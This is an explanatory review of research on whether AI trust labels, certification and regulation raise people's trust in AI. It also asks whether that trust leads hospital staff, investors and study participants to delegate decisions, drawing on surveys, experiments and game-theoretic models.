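The factor for the effect of the labels on trust was about 7 × 10²³¹. This leaves practically no doubt that people rated the colours differently, but it does not measure how large the difference was. The result is unsurprising, because participants had just learned that red meant low trustworthiness and each of them saw all three colours in turn, so giving red products high ratings would have meant ignoring the instructions.

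### Who issues the label?

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, tested seals for AI systems in a preregistered online study. In general, the seals did not affect participants' trust, but they did raise it among people who trusted the issuing institution.

Scharowski and colleagues suggest that people who cannot judge an AI system may rely on their trust in the certifier instead, which could explain this result. If so, a seal from an institution people distrust would have little effect, however strict its tests were.

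Trust in the issuer may help explain why other experiments found clearer effects. Scharowski and colleagues used a non-profit foundation's label. De Almeida and colleagues told their UK participants that a foundation specialising in AI had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. Many people would find both issuers credible, but neither team compared different issuers. People who trust certifiers may also differ from others in other ways, such as how much they know about technology. A better test would show everyone the same seal and randomly vary which institution is named as its issuer.

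Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about what would make a label convincing. The interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess. One suggested a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest". TRUSTe, which earned fees from the websites it certified, would not have met this standard. Interviewees also wanted to know who had written the criteria, and worried that many competing labels would confuse people. One said this had happened with organic food.

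Some participants noticed that the label did not show how often the AI was right. They said that, without accuracy figures, a label could lead to "blind trust". The label's reliability criteria include measures to keep a service running, but a recruiter could easily take "reliable" to mean that a hiring tool usually picks the right candidates. Fairness was even less clear, with only two of the 12 interviewees saying that the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, compared with 11 for security.

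The survey participants had similar reservations. Although 81% preferred an AI system with a label, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants most wanted a seal to verify the AI system, but they understood verification seals the least. People may therefore trust a seal more because it seems to show that the system had the check they want, without knowing whether anyone carried it out.

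If users don't know who issued an official certificate, it may have less effect than the labels in these experiments. On a medical device with a CE mark, for example, the outside examiner is identified only by a number, which a nurse is unlikely to recognise.

Calling a system trustworthy is different from certifying it. Pfeuffer cites an experiment by Dorsch and Deroy (2025) on describing AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable". Anyone can use these words, including the manufacturer, so people's reactions to them are poor evidence of how they would react to an outside assessment.

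### Can a label raise trust that is already high?

The effect of a label may also depend on how much people already trust the system. Tausch and colleagues describe the trust tipping point, an idea introduced by Adam and colleagues in 2020, in which labels can raise trust in systems that seem less trustworthy than a certain threshold but have little effect above it. A nurse who already trusts a well-known manufacturer may learn nothing from a certificate, but the same certificate might persuade her to try a tool from a company she has never heard of.

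The Swiss survey fits this idea, since trust rose by 9.1 points where it began at 49 out of 100 and by 6.6 points where it began at 67. But people who begin with a high rating also have less room to raise it. Someone who starts at 95 can add only 5 points, even if the label impresses them.

The UK study gives less support to the idea that labels work better on systems people doubt. Without a label, people rated high-stakes systems about 0.35 points lower on competence than low-stakes systems. If the idea were right, the label should have raised cognitive trust more for the high-stakes systems, but the increase was almost the same for both. Both starting points may have been below the threshold below which labels help, but that is hard to test without a prediction of where the threshold is.

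If there is a tipping point, certificates will mainly affect trust in systems that people doubt. This would be useful when the doubts are mistaken. But a nurse may distrust a tool because she has seen it misjudge sick children. If a certificate for adult triage led her to set that experience aside, she would trust the tool more with children despite having good reason not to.

Familiarity with the labels may also help explain the mixed results. Tausch and colleagues mention a 2008 study in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants didn't understand or recognise them. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2016), who found that seals increased trust in online shops and eased concerns about them.

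Researchers who explain a label just before asking about trust remove much of this problem. The amount of text on the label can also matter. In the study of 232 people, the detailed label named seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the simple one left out. People who saw the detailed label rated the system 0.55 points higher for cognitive trust and 0.41 points higher for affective trust, although they had learned nothing more about how well the system worked.

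A busy nurse who glances at a seal on a login screen gets no such explanation, so these experiments may overstate how much a certificate would affect her. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of their label may limit how well the results apply to everyday life. They also did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

### What can't ratings of imaginary systems show?

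Scharowski and colleagues defend the use of imaginary systems by arguing that people have no earlier experience with them that could distort the results. They also cite research proposing that people behave in such scenarios much as they do in real life. Pfeuffer used invented products so that she could study how trustworthy they seemed separately from how trustworthy they were.

But MyJob has no error rate, so no level of trust in it is too high or too low, and experiments like these cannot show whether a label improves calibration. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of research on AI systems that explain their decisions, writing that studies of calibration often use general ratings of trust without evidence of how well the system performs. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK worked through 15 cases with an AI system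 that classified skin lesions.

People's trust may also change once they have used a system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of a research paper, describes an online study in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, participants gave certified systems an average trust rating of 3.53, compared with 3.19 for uncertified ones. They were also slightly less vigilant towards certified systems, with an average of 3.67, compared with 3.87 for uncertified ones.

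Once people had used the AI, certification no longer directly affected their trust, and the system's reliability mattered most. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, which reduced their trust in it. This account is second-hand and needs checking against the paper. If it is correct, a certificate may help persuade a hospital to try a triage tool but have little direct effect on its nurses' trust in the tool two years later.

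Most of these experiments also measure only what people say. To learn whether people would act on a label, researchers need to give them a decision to make. Tausch and colleagues had participants decide how much money to let an automated adviser invest, and *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) examines whether people adopt an AI system whose quality they cannot see.

Job applicants who rate their trust in MyJob also don't choose whether to delegate decisions to it, because the employer has already given it the power to decide who gets an interview. A test of delegation would have to ask the recruiter, who can still read the rejected applications.

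## Does regulation raise public trust in AI in general?

The label experiments measured trust in single systems, but regulation might also make people trust AI as a whole. A nurse who has never looked for a certificate may still trust triage software because they assume no hospital could legally use a dangerous tool.

Polls find that large majorities want AI laws, but this doesn't show that regulation raises trust in AI. Wanting laws, trusting a government to enforce them, and trusting AI because the laws exist are three different attitudes. For example, a patient may want strict rules because she distrusts AI, doubt that her government will enforce them, and feel no better about AI once they pass.

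### Do people want AI laws?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They found that 70% thought regulation was necessary, but only 43% thought current laws were adequate. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The auditing and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the study, though the University of Melbourne team worked independently.

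The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, surveyed 1,928 adults in the UK in late 2025. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reports that 89% thought it important for AI to have independent regulation and 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's, so at least 73% held both views. Parker works for the institute and uses the results to argue for stricter rules, so she has an interest in how they look. The results still show that people can want regulation while doubting the government that would introduce it.

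### Do people trust the regulators?

Pew Research Center has surveyed people on how much they trust various governments to regulate AI effectively. They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "no trust", and the published figures combine the first two (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). The 2025 figures below come from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), and the later ones from Pew Research Center (2026).

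| Regulator | Median share who trust it, 2025 (25 countries) | Median share who trust it, 2026 (12 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and ran two American surveys that year with 3,605 and 5,023 participants, IT-Online reported. The 2026 survey covered 13,696 adults between 8 February and 13 May. Pew chose different countries the second time, mostly middle-income ones, where people tend to have a better opinion of China, so the table does not show that trust in the EU collapsed.

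People usually trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trust these three powers. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% trust their own country to do this, with national figures from 22% in Greece to 89% in India (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*).

Much of this trust seems to reflect what people think of a government in general. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In the United States, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own country to do so. By contrast, people across political orientations in the UK commonly want AI laws, according to the research organisation NatCen. Voters can therefore support a law even if they wouldn't trust the government enforcing it.

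Answers also depend on the question. About seven in ten Germans told Pew that they trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. But The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports that 68% of 1,001 Germans polled by Forsa had little or no confidence in German and European policies to limit AI's possible negative effects. People may trust the EU to write sensible rules without expecting the rules to prevent much harm. The TÜV Association, which represents German inspection and certification companies, commissioned the poll. It used the results to call for swift implementation of the AI Act, which could bring its members business.

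Figures for the United States show a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, collects surveys from other organisations. According to the news site dev.ua, the Index reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. Pew's figure for Americans was 44%. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively" rather than "responsibly", and offered "some" trust as an answer, which may have attracted people with mild doubts.

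### Would laws make people more comfortable with AI?

The figure that seems closest to measuring an effect of regulation comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, 3,513 UK residents answered a question about what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI. They could choose several answers from a list, and 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% information about how AI had reached a decision.

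Passing a law might not make 72% of people more comfortable. The participants were predicting their reaction to something that hadn't happened, and people often predict their own feelings badly. They also had to imagine the law. The option in the first survey, in 2022, described laws that "prohibit certain uses of technologies and guide the use of all AI technologies", according to Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’*. Someone who chose it may have been picturing rules that work well, whereas a real law comes with exemptions, delays and news stories about companies that break it.

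People who simply want AI laws can also easily use this question to say so, because they can tick every option they like without saying how much more comfortable they would be. The share choosing laws rose from 62% in the first survey to 72% in the second, while concern about AI also rose. The increase may therefore mean that more people feel unprotected, rather than that laws now reassure people more. The institute also advises caution in comparing the two surveys because their samples differed in composition.

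Gillespie and colleagues asked a similar question about trust. They found that 84% of participants agreed they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed responsible use, and 83% agreed if the system adhered to international AI standards. Assurance by an independent third party, the option closest to certification, had the lowest share, at 74%. Participants rated each option separately, and their answers are also predictions rather than measured effects.

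Researchers could test whether knowing about a real law affects trust in AI by telling a random half of participants about it and then asking everyone how much they trust AI. The experiment would not test whether the law makes AI more trustworthy over time.

### Do people who approve of the rules trust AI more?

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of why some people trust AI more than others. Each factor's coefficient measures how strongly it is associated with trust after controlling for the other factors. "Institutional" factors had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks.

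The researchers conclude that institutional safeguards are the most important route to trust. But their institutional factor combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to develop and use AI in the public interest. Someone who thinks technology companies develop AI in the public interest comes close to trusting AI. A lawmaker therefore cannot use the 0.62 to estimate how much a better law would raise trust.

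The participants also answered all the questions at one time, so trust in AI may have shaped their views of the law. A person who thinks AI is safe has little reason to find the current rules inadequate. Pew's results point to the same problem. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. But in Brazil and Mexico, excited people were also more likely to trust foreign regulators. Among Brazilians, 58% of excited people trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 30% of concerned people. Among Mexicans, 56% of excited people trusted China, compared with 32% of concerned people. General optimism about AI, or about large institutions, would explain these differences better than the content of any law, because people who were excited about AI because their own country's rules protected them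 would have less reason to trust foreign regulators.

Comparing countries doesn't show whether regulation raises trust either. Germans are among the Europeans with comparatively low trust in AI at work, according to a chart in Stanford HAI's chapter, even though about two-thirds or more of them trust their country to regulate it. Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI is lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%). But these economies differ in many ways besides their laws, and a country may regulate AI because its public is already wary of it.

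### Has the AI Act changed anything?

The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison comes from 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. The EU adopted the AI Act between the two surveys. The average rating of whether current laws were adequate was 4.0 both times, and in Germany the share who considered them adequate fell from 41% to 31%. Adopting the Act evidently didn't convince Germans that the law now protected them. But few of its duties applied yet, and worries about AI had grown after the release of ChatGPT, so the German figure might have fallen further without the Act.

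A better test would compare the change in the EU with the change in similar countries that have no such law:

Effect = (EU after − EU before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose average trust rises from 40 to 46 out of 100 in the EU, and from 40 to 44 elsewhere. The estimated effect of regulation is 2 points rather than 6, because trust in the EU would probably have risen by 4 points anyway. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, so researchers still have time to measure trust beforehand.

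Any effect may be small at first, because few people know about the law. In the Forsa survey, 72% of Germans had never heard of the AI Act. If hearing of it had raised a person's trust by 10 points, average trust in Germany would have risen by only 2.8 points. More people may know about the Act by now, since the survey seems to date from late 2024. The law could also raise trust among people who have never heard of it by keeping bad systems off the market, but that trust would come from how well AI works rather than from its approval.

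### Which parts of trust can a law reach?

In *Regulating for trust*, Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024) question the assumption that the right regulation will produce trust. They use research on trust in automation to identify 16 factors that affect trust, and examine how far regulation can change each one. They argue that some kinds of rule are much more likely to influence trust than others.

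They think one of the more promising kinds limits the tasks that AI may perform. A ban on unsupervised AI triage for children would change what the hospital's tool does on every shift, whether or not the nurse had heard of it. They expect less from measures that make people aware of automation complacency and bias. A plausible reason is that a training course has to change how the nurse thinks, and she may forget it by the time the waiting room is full.

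Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much any rule changes trust. It does suggest that a question about "laws and regulations" in general is too broad, because a ban, a training requirement and a certificate would affect trust in different ways.

People's trust may also depend on who enforces the rules, just as the effect of a seal can depend on who issues it. In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König argue that citizens' view of the regulator may matter more than their view of the technology.

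Leidorf-Tidå and König study this with a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge imaginary options whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. They ask which ways of regulating AI citizens expect to be most effective. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, use the same method with a representative sample of 1,200 people in Spain. Their participants judge imaginary EU agencies that differ in how the management board and ethics committee represent member states and interest groups, and in whether the agency's decisions are binding.

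Such experiments can help a government design an agency that people trust. To show that this trust carries over to AI, researchers would also have to ask participants how much they would trust a system the agency had approved.

### What happens if people trust regulation unconditionally?

So far, more trust has looked like a benefit for lawmakers. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, use a mathematical model to show how it could weaken regulation. The model has three groups:

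- Users either trust an AI system and use it, or don't use it.
- Developers build either safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI.
- Regulators either enforce the rules, which also costs money, or don't.

The model uses evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy members of their own group who are doing better than they are. It doesn't assume that people are fully rational or know everything about the others.

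The table shows what each side gets when users trust the system, using values from one of the researchers' simulations. A sale is worth 4 to the developer, and the regulator receives 4 in funding whenever users adopt AI. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. If the regulator catches an unsafe developer, the developer loses 1.5 and the regulator pays another 0.5 to punish it. The letter *e* stands for the fraction of the normal benefit that users get from unsafe AI, and is negative if the AI does them more harm than good.

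| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4*e* | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4*e* | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the developer does, the regulator is better off not enforcing, because it is funded either way. Regulators therefore learn not to enforce. An unsafe developer then gets a payoff of 4 and a safe one 3.5, so developers stop making their AI safe. Users keep trusting unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful to them (*e* is above zero), but end up not using AI at all if it harms them.

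Larger fines don't help. If *x* is the share of users who trust AI and *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules, safe development pays only when

*x* × *z* > cost of safety / fine.

With a cost of 0.5 and a fine of 1.5, the left side must exceed one third. A fine of 15 would lower this threshold to one thirtieth, but *z* falls towards zero as regulators stop enforcing, so it eventually drops below any threshold.

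Governments could pay regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. In the model, this works until most developers are safe. Regulators then have nobody left to catch, so they save money by not enforcing, and unsafe developers return. In some simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

A more stable solution is for users to trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses its users and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 4, while one that does gets 3.5 if developers are safe. When regulators enforce the rules, safe developers get 3.5 and unsafe ones get 2.5, so developers choose safety. This fails when enforcement is too expensive. If it costs 5, a regulator that enforces the rules loses 1 even when everyone uses AI, so it does better not to enforce them.

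Unconditional trust removes the pressure on regulators because users behave the same way whether or not anyone enforces the rules. For example, a nurse who trusts every triage tool because "the government regulates these things" will use the tools just as much if the regulator is careless.

The result depends heavily on how regulators are funded. The model assumes that their funding comes from adoption, which fits a private auditor whose business grows with the AI market. A government agency may receive its budget even if nobody uses AI. The model also leaves out that politicians may punish an agency after an accident. Discerning users need to know how good the regulators are, but most Germans in the Forsa survey hadn't heard of the law. A hospital's purchasing department is better placed than a patient to judge the regulators.

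*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds repeated use. Users meet the same developer many times and can pay to check whether its AI is safe. In this model, trust means checking less often. Unsafe developers face a fixed penalty, and regulators no longer make choices.

Suppose a sale is worth 4, safety costs 1 and the penalty is 0.5. If users never check, a developer earns 3 per round with safe AI and 3.5 with unsafe AI. But if users check and leave after one bad experience, an unsafe developer makes only one sale and averages 0.035 per round over 100 rounds, while a safe one still earns 3.

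In the researchers' model, safe and widely used AI emerges when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety and it is still practical for users to check the AI at least occasionally. Neither regulation alone nor blind trust reliably produces this outcome. Some users check every time until the AI has been safe for several rounds in a row, then check only now and then. A user who needs ten safe rounds and then checks a tenth of the time makes about 19 checks in 100 rounds.

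But each developer in this model is either safe or unsafe from start to finish. A real company could sell a safe triage tool until nurses were checking only one case in ten, and then cut costs in an update that made the tool less safe. On average, the nurses would use the worse version ten times before checking it once.

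## Do people hand more decisions to systems they trust more?

The second step of the claim is that hospital staff act on their trust, so a nurse who trusts the triage tool more will let it make more decisions. If staff don't act on their trust, a certificate that raises it changes little in the hospital.

In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated factory. Operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes this comparison between trust and self-confidence as a classic way to model delegation. Two nurses who both rate a tool 7 out of 10 can therefore use it differently. If one rates herself 5 and the other rates herself 9, only the first will let the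 tool decide.

### Trust, self-confidence and effort

A simple expected-value rule can combine this comparison with the stakes of a decision and the effort it takes. For a nurse who is deciding whether to delegate a case:

- *p* is how often she thinks the tool is right.
- *q* is how often she thinks she is right herself.
- *S* is the stakes, meaning how much better a right decision is than a wrong one.
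- *c* is the effort she saves by letting the tool decide, in the same units as the stakes.

Delegating looks worthwhile to her if

(*p* − *q*) × *S* + *c* > 0.

If delegating saves no effort, *c* is zero and only the comparison between *p* and *q* matters. Suppose a label raises nurses' estimates of the tool's accuracy from 75% to 82%. A nurse who puts her own accuracy at 80% switches from deciding for herself to delegating. A nurse who puts hers at 90% still decides for herself, even though her estimate of the tool rose just as much.

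The label therefore changes the behaviour only of people who rate themselves between 75% and 82%. If nurses' self-ratings were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, 14% of nurses would fall in that range. The rest would either delegate without the label or still prefer their own judgment.

Whether the change improves decisions depends on the tool's actual accuracy. If the first nurse is correct that she is right 80% of the time, and the tool is right 85% of the time, the label has led her to a better choice. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, following it raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 30 per 100 patients.

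Now suppose a nurse would pay $5 to avoid the effort of deciding a case. The table shows how much the nurse who rates her own accuracy at 90% expects to lose by letting a less accurate tool decide.

| Stakes | Expected loss without the label | Expected loss with the label | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $3.00 | $1.60 | Delegates either way |
| $50 | $7.50 | $4.00 | Delegates only with the label |
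| $1,000 | $150 | $80 | Decides for herself either way |

When the stakes are low, she delegates to an uncertified tool that she considers worse than herself, and the saved effort is enough to explain why. The label makes a difference only in the middle row, where the expected loss falls from above $5 to below it.

The rule counts all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a heart attack is worse than rushing a healthy patient to a doctor. It also ignores blame and any satisfaction people get from deciding for themselves.

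It is hard to predict whether people will hand over difficult decisions, because difficulty can lower both *p* and *q*. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people use automated aids, describes two opposing effects. People who find a task hard may depend on automation even when they would do better alone. But automation also tends to make more mistakes on hard tasks, and people who notice these mistakes may trust and use it less.

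### How well does trust predict reliance?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on how trust in automation correlates with dependence on it, their term for reliance. They found that the correlation across people was "quite low" on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Raising a particular person's trust could still affect how much she delegates. Suppose one nurse rates the tool at 70% and herself at 60%, while another rates the tool at 80% and herself at 90%. The second nurse trusts the tool more but delegates less. If a certificate raised her rating of the tool to 92%, she might start to delegate. Experiments that change randomly chosen people's trust in a tool are therefore better evidence about certificates than comparisons between trusting and distrustful people.

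Some studies cannot show whether people rely more on systems they trust more, because they treat reliance as trust. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2019 study that defined trust as the percentage of a machine's predictions that people follow.

General attitudes seem to be an unreliable guide to how much people rely on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI advice, but Biswas and colleagues found that people who generally trusted automation more also delegated more.

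In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants had to identify sources of carbohydrate with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its incorrect suggestions, but trust was not significantly correlated with following its correct ones. This may be because people who doubt an AI often reach the right answer themselves, so their choices look the same as those of people who trust it. For participants' overall decisions, trust was not significantly correlated with reliance, whether the AI was right or wrong.

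### Beliefs about accuracy

Biswas and colleagues measured both sides of Lee and Moray's comparison. They had 240 people in the United States check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and for each one participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer.

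After every question, participants saw the correct answer. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right and how confident they were in their own ability.

Both ratings predicted the next choice in the expected direction. In a model that included both, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, a 7-point rise in belief in the AI's accuracy, as in the label example, would raise that chance to about 53%. A 7-point rise in self-confidence instead would lower it to about 47%.

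People switch less sharply than the rule implies. A label that raised perceived accuracy by 7 points would change only a few decisions in a hundred, if beliefs that come from a label affect decisions the way these beliefs do. The two coefficients are similar in size, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance, although the researchers call belief in the AI the stronger influence.

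Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to another. A 10-point higher rating of the AI at the end of one task was associated with a 3-point higher rating at the start of the next, although its accuracy on trips was unrelated to its accuracy on grammar. Trust based on a certificate for adult triage might spread to decisions about children in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

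Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but too little. The researchers compared them with an ideal Bayesian learner, for whom the change in belief after each answer is

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*).

Here, *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the learner's belief before the answer, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. The strength of her initial belief, *n*, is expressed as a number of earlier answers.

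For example, a nurse might start out believing that a tool is right 82% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen nine of its answers. If the first answer is wrong, she should lower her estimate by 0.82 / 10, or about 8 points. The participants adjusted by about half as much as they should have, which for her would mean about 4 points. So if a label gives people too high an opinion of a tool, they may correct that opinion more slowly than the evidence warrants.

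### Algorithm aversion

Researchers have also found the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which people see an algorithm make a few errors and lose more trust in it than the evidence justifies. Biswas and colleagues note that people may then rely on the algorithm less even when it performs better than they do.

Suppose a triage tool is right 90% of the time and a nurse is right 80% of the time. After she sees it wrongly send a stroke patient to the waiting room, her rating of it drops from 85% to 60%, and she goes back to making every decision herself. She then makes twice as many mistakes as the tool would have.

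This can be consistent with the finding that people change their beliefs too little, because that finding is an average over all participants and over both right and wrong answers. Some people could overreact to an error while most underreact to most answers. The experiment also offered only small bonuses, and a wrong answer about a picture is easier to forgive than a missed stroke.

Algorithm aversion could limit how much people delegate to certified systems. A nurse might start using a tool because it is certified, then stop after it makes one memorable mistake.

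### Delegating without trust

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed people who delegated a lot to AI despite having little trust in it. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, working with an AI agent that could write and run the code. Before the task, the participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it.

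The researchers classified six participants as sceptical of AI and 14 as trusting. According to their records of each session, five of the six sceptics left model building to the agent, compared with eight of the 14 trusting participants. Only four people reviewed the agent's work critically, and all four were data science experts who trusted AI.

The designer with the lowest trust score said she was uncomfortable asking the AI to do something she didn't know how to do. "But I need to," she added. Her choice fits Lee and Moray's comparison because she had little confidence in the AI but even less in herself. The time limit also made saving effort more valuable.

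Novices also tended to underestimate how much they delegated. Before the session, participants rated their usual involvement on a five-level scale, from leaving everything to the AI to full human involvement. The researchers later used the same scale to rate what each person had done. On average, the 12 novices had rated their involvement about one level too high. Seven overestimated it and none underestimated it. The eight experts were close to accurate on average.

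The gap may exist partly because participants were describing their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar to many of them. Ma and colleagues present their findings as ideas for larger studies to test. Still, a hospital that asks inexperienced staff how closely they supervise a tool should probably also check records of what they do.

### Do people give a certified adviser more money?

The investment experiment by Tausch and colleagues comes closest to testing the first two steps of the claim together. The 520 participants in Germany divided an imaginary inheritance of €100,000 between an adviser and an account where the money would lose value to inflation.

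The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four advisers. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot. One came with no information about its quality, and another had a certificate from TÜV, an organisation that Germans know for inspecting cars. The third had been formally verified, which means someone had proved mathematically that it behaves as specified. The fourth adviser was a certified human.

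| Adviser | Average trust (1–5) | Average sum | Median sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust and the sum invested did not differ significantly between the three AI advisers. With the certificate, people trusted the adviser slightly less and invested about €2,800 more, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

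The verified adviser's higher median is also weak evidence. Many participants chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices can move the median a long way. A statistical test that compared the ranks of the sums found no significant difference.

The sums varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect runs from roughly −€5,000 to +€10,000. A modest effect therefore remains possible, but a large effect on these participants is unlikely.

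The certificate's wording may be partly responsible. The researchers told participants that the certified FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly." Few real seals carry such a warning, and participants who read it and didn't trust FinBot more had arguably understood the certificate well. The money was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by choosing carelessly.

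The certificate didn't raise trust, but people who trusted their adviser more gave it more money. Among participants with an AI adviser, trust explained 24% of the variation in how much they gave. This is some evidence that trust leads people to hand over decisions, but it is only a correlation. The paper is also unclear about whether participants rated their trust before choosing how much to give, which would be necessary to test whether trust affected the amount.

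Even if the whole correlation were causal, a label would affect delegation less than trust, measured in standard deviations. Across all four groups, the correlation between trust and the amount of money delegated was 0.46. A more persuasive label that raised trust by half a standard deviation would then raise the amount by 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 standard deviations, or about €7,000 of the €100,000.

Investment results had a much larger effect on trust. The researchers told half the participants that their adviser had earned 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust afterwards was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the first group, although participants also read that market conditions were partly responsible. A five-year return is weak evidence of an adviser's skill because it also depends on the market.

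### Choosing a better system or delegating more often

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* describes an experiment in which delegation affected real earnings. In each of 30 rounds, participants judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review. They could answer themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer.

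Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score for each one. The scores helped but could mislead, because one in three bad systems also had a high score. The scores were therefore similar to an imperfect certificate, although they were test results rather than a third party's approval.

Bayes' rule shows how useful a high score was. If 60% of the systems are bad, 40% are good and have high scores, and another 20% are bad but have high scores anyway. A system with a high score is therefore good with a probability of 40 / 60, or two thirds. Its expected accuracy is

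(2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 15%) = 65%.

The table gives the same calculation for all three markets in the experiment. The last column combines participants who saw scores with those who didn't.

| Bad systems | Expected accuracy, random system | Expected accuracy, high score | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 60% | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

The researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. In the middle market, a score should therefore have made delegating a better choice than answering alone, as the label did for the nurse who rated herself at 80%.

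But the scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated in any of the markets. Participants who saw scores did avoid bad systems more often, and in the first two markets they got about one more answer in ten right. When 90% of the systems were bad, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Delegation may not have risen in the middle market partly because people were already delegating too much. Participants without scores had to learn from experience how many systems were bad, and in this market they underestimated the number. Many may have expected a randomly chosen system to do better than they would.

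If certificates work the same way, a hospital that can see which triage tools have passed a test will buy a better one but may not let it decide more cases. Certification would then be beneficial without causing the gradual handover described in the claim. But participants in the experiment got a new set of systems in every round, so it cannot show what happens when people use one approved system for years.

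The researchers also showed a separate group of 30 people a second score that removed all doubt about which systems were good. These people delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than they would have by delegating everything, a loss of almost a fifth.

The researchers suggest that these participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Another possible reason is that delegating could take more effort than answering, which would make *c* negative in the rule. Only one of the ten systems in this group's market was good, participants had to move the cursor over the systems to see their scores, and the list changed every round.

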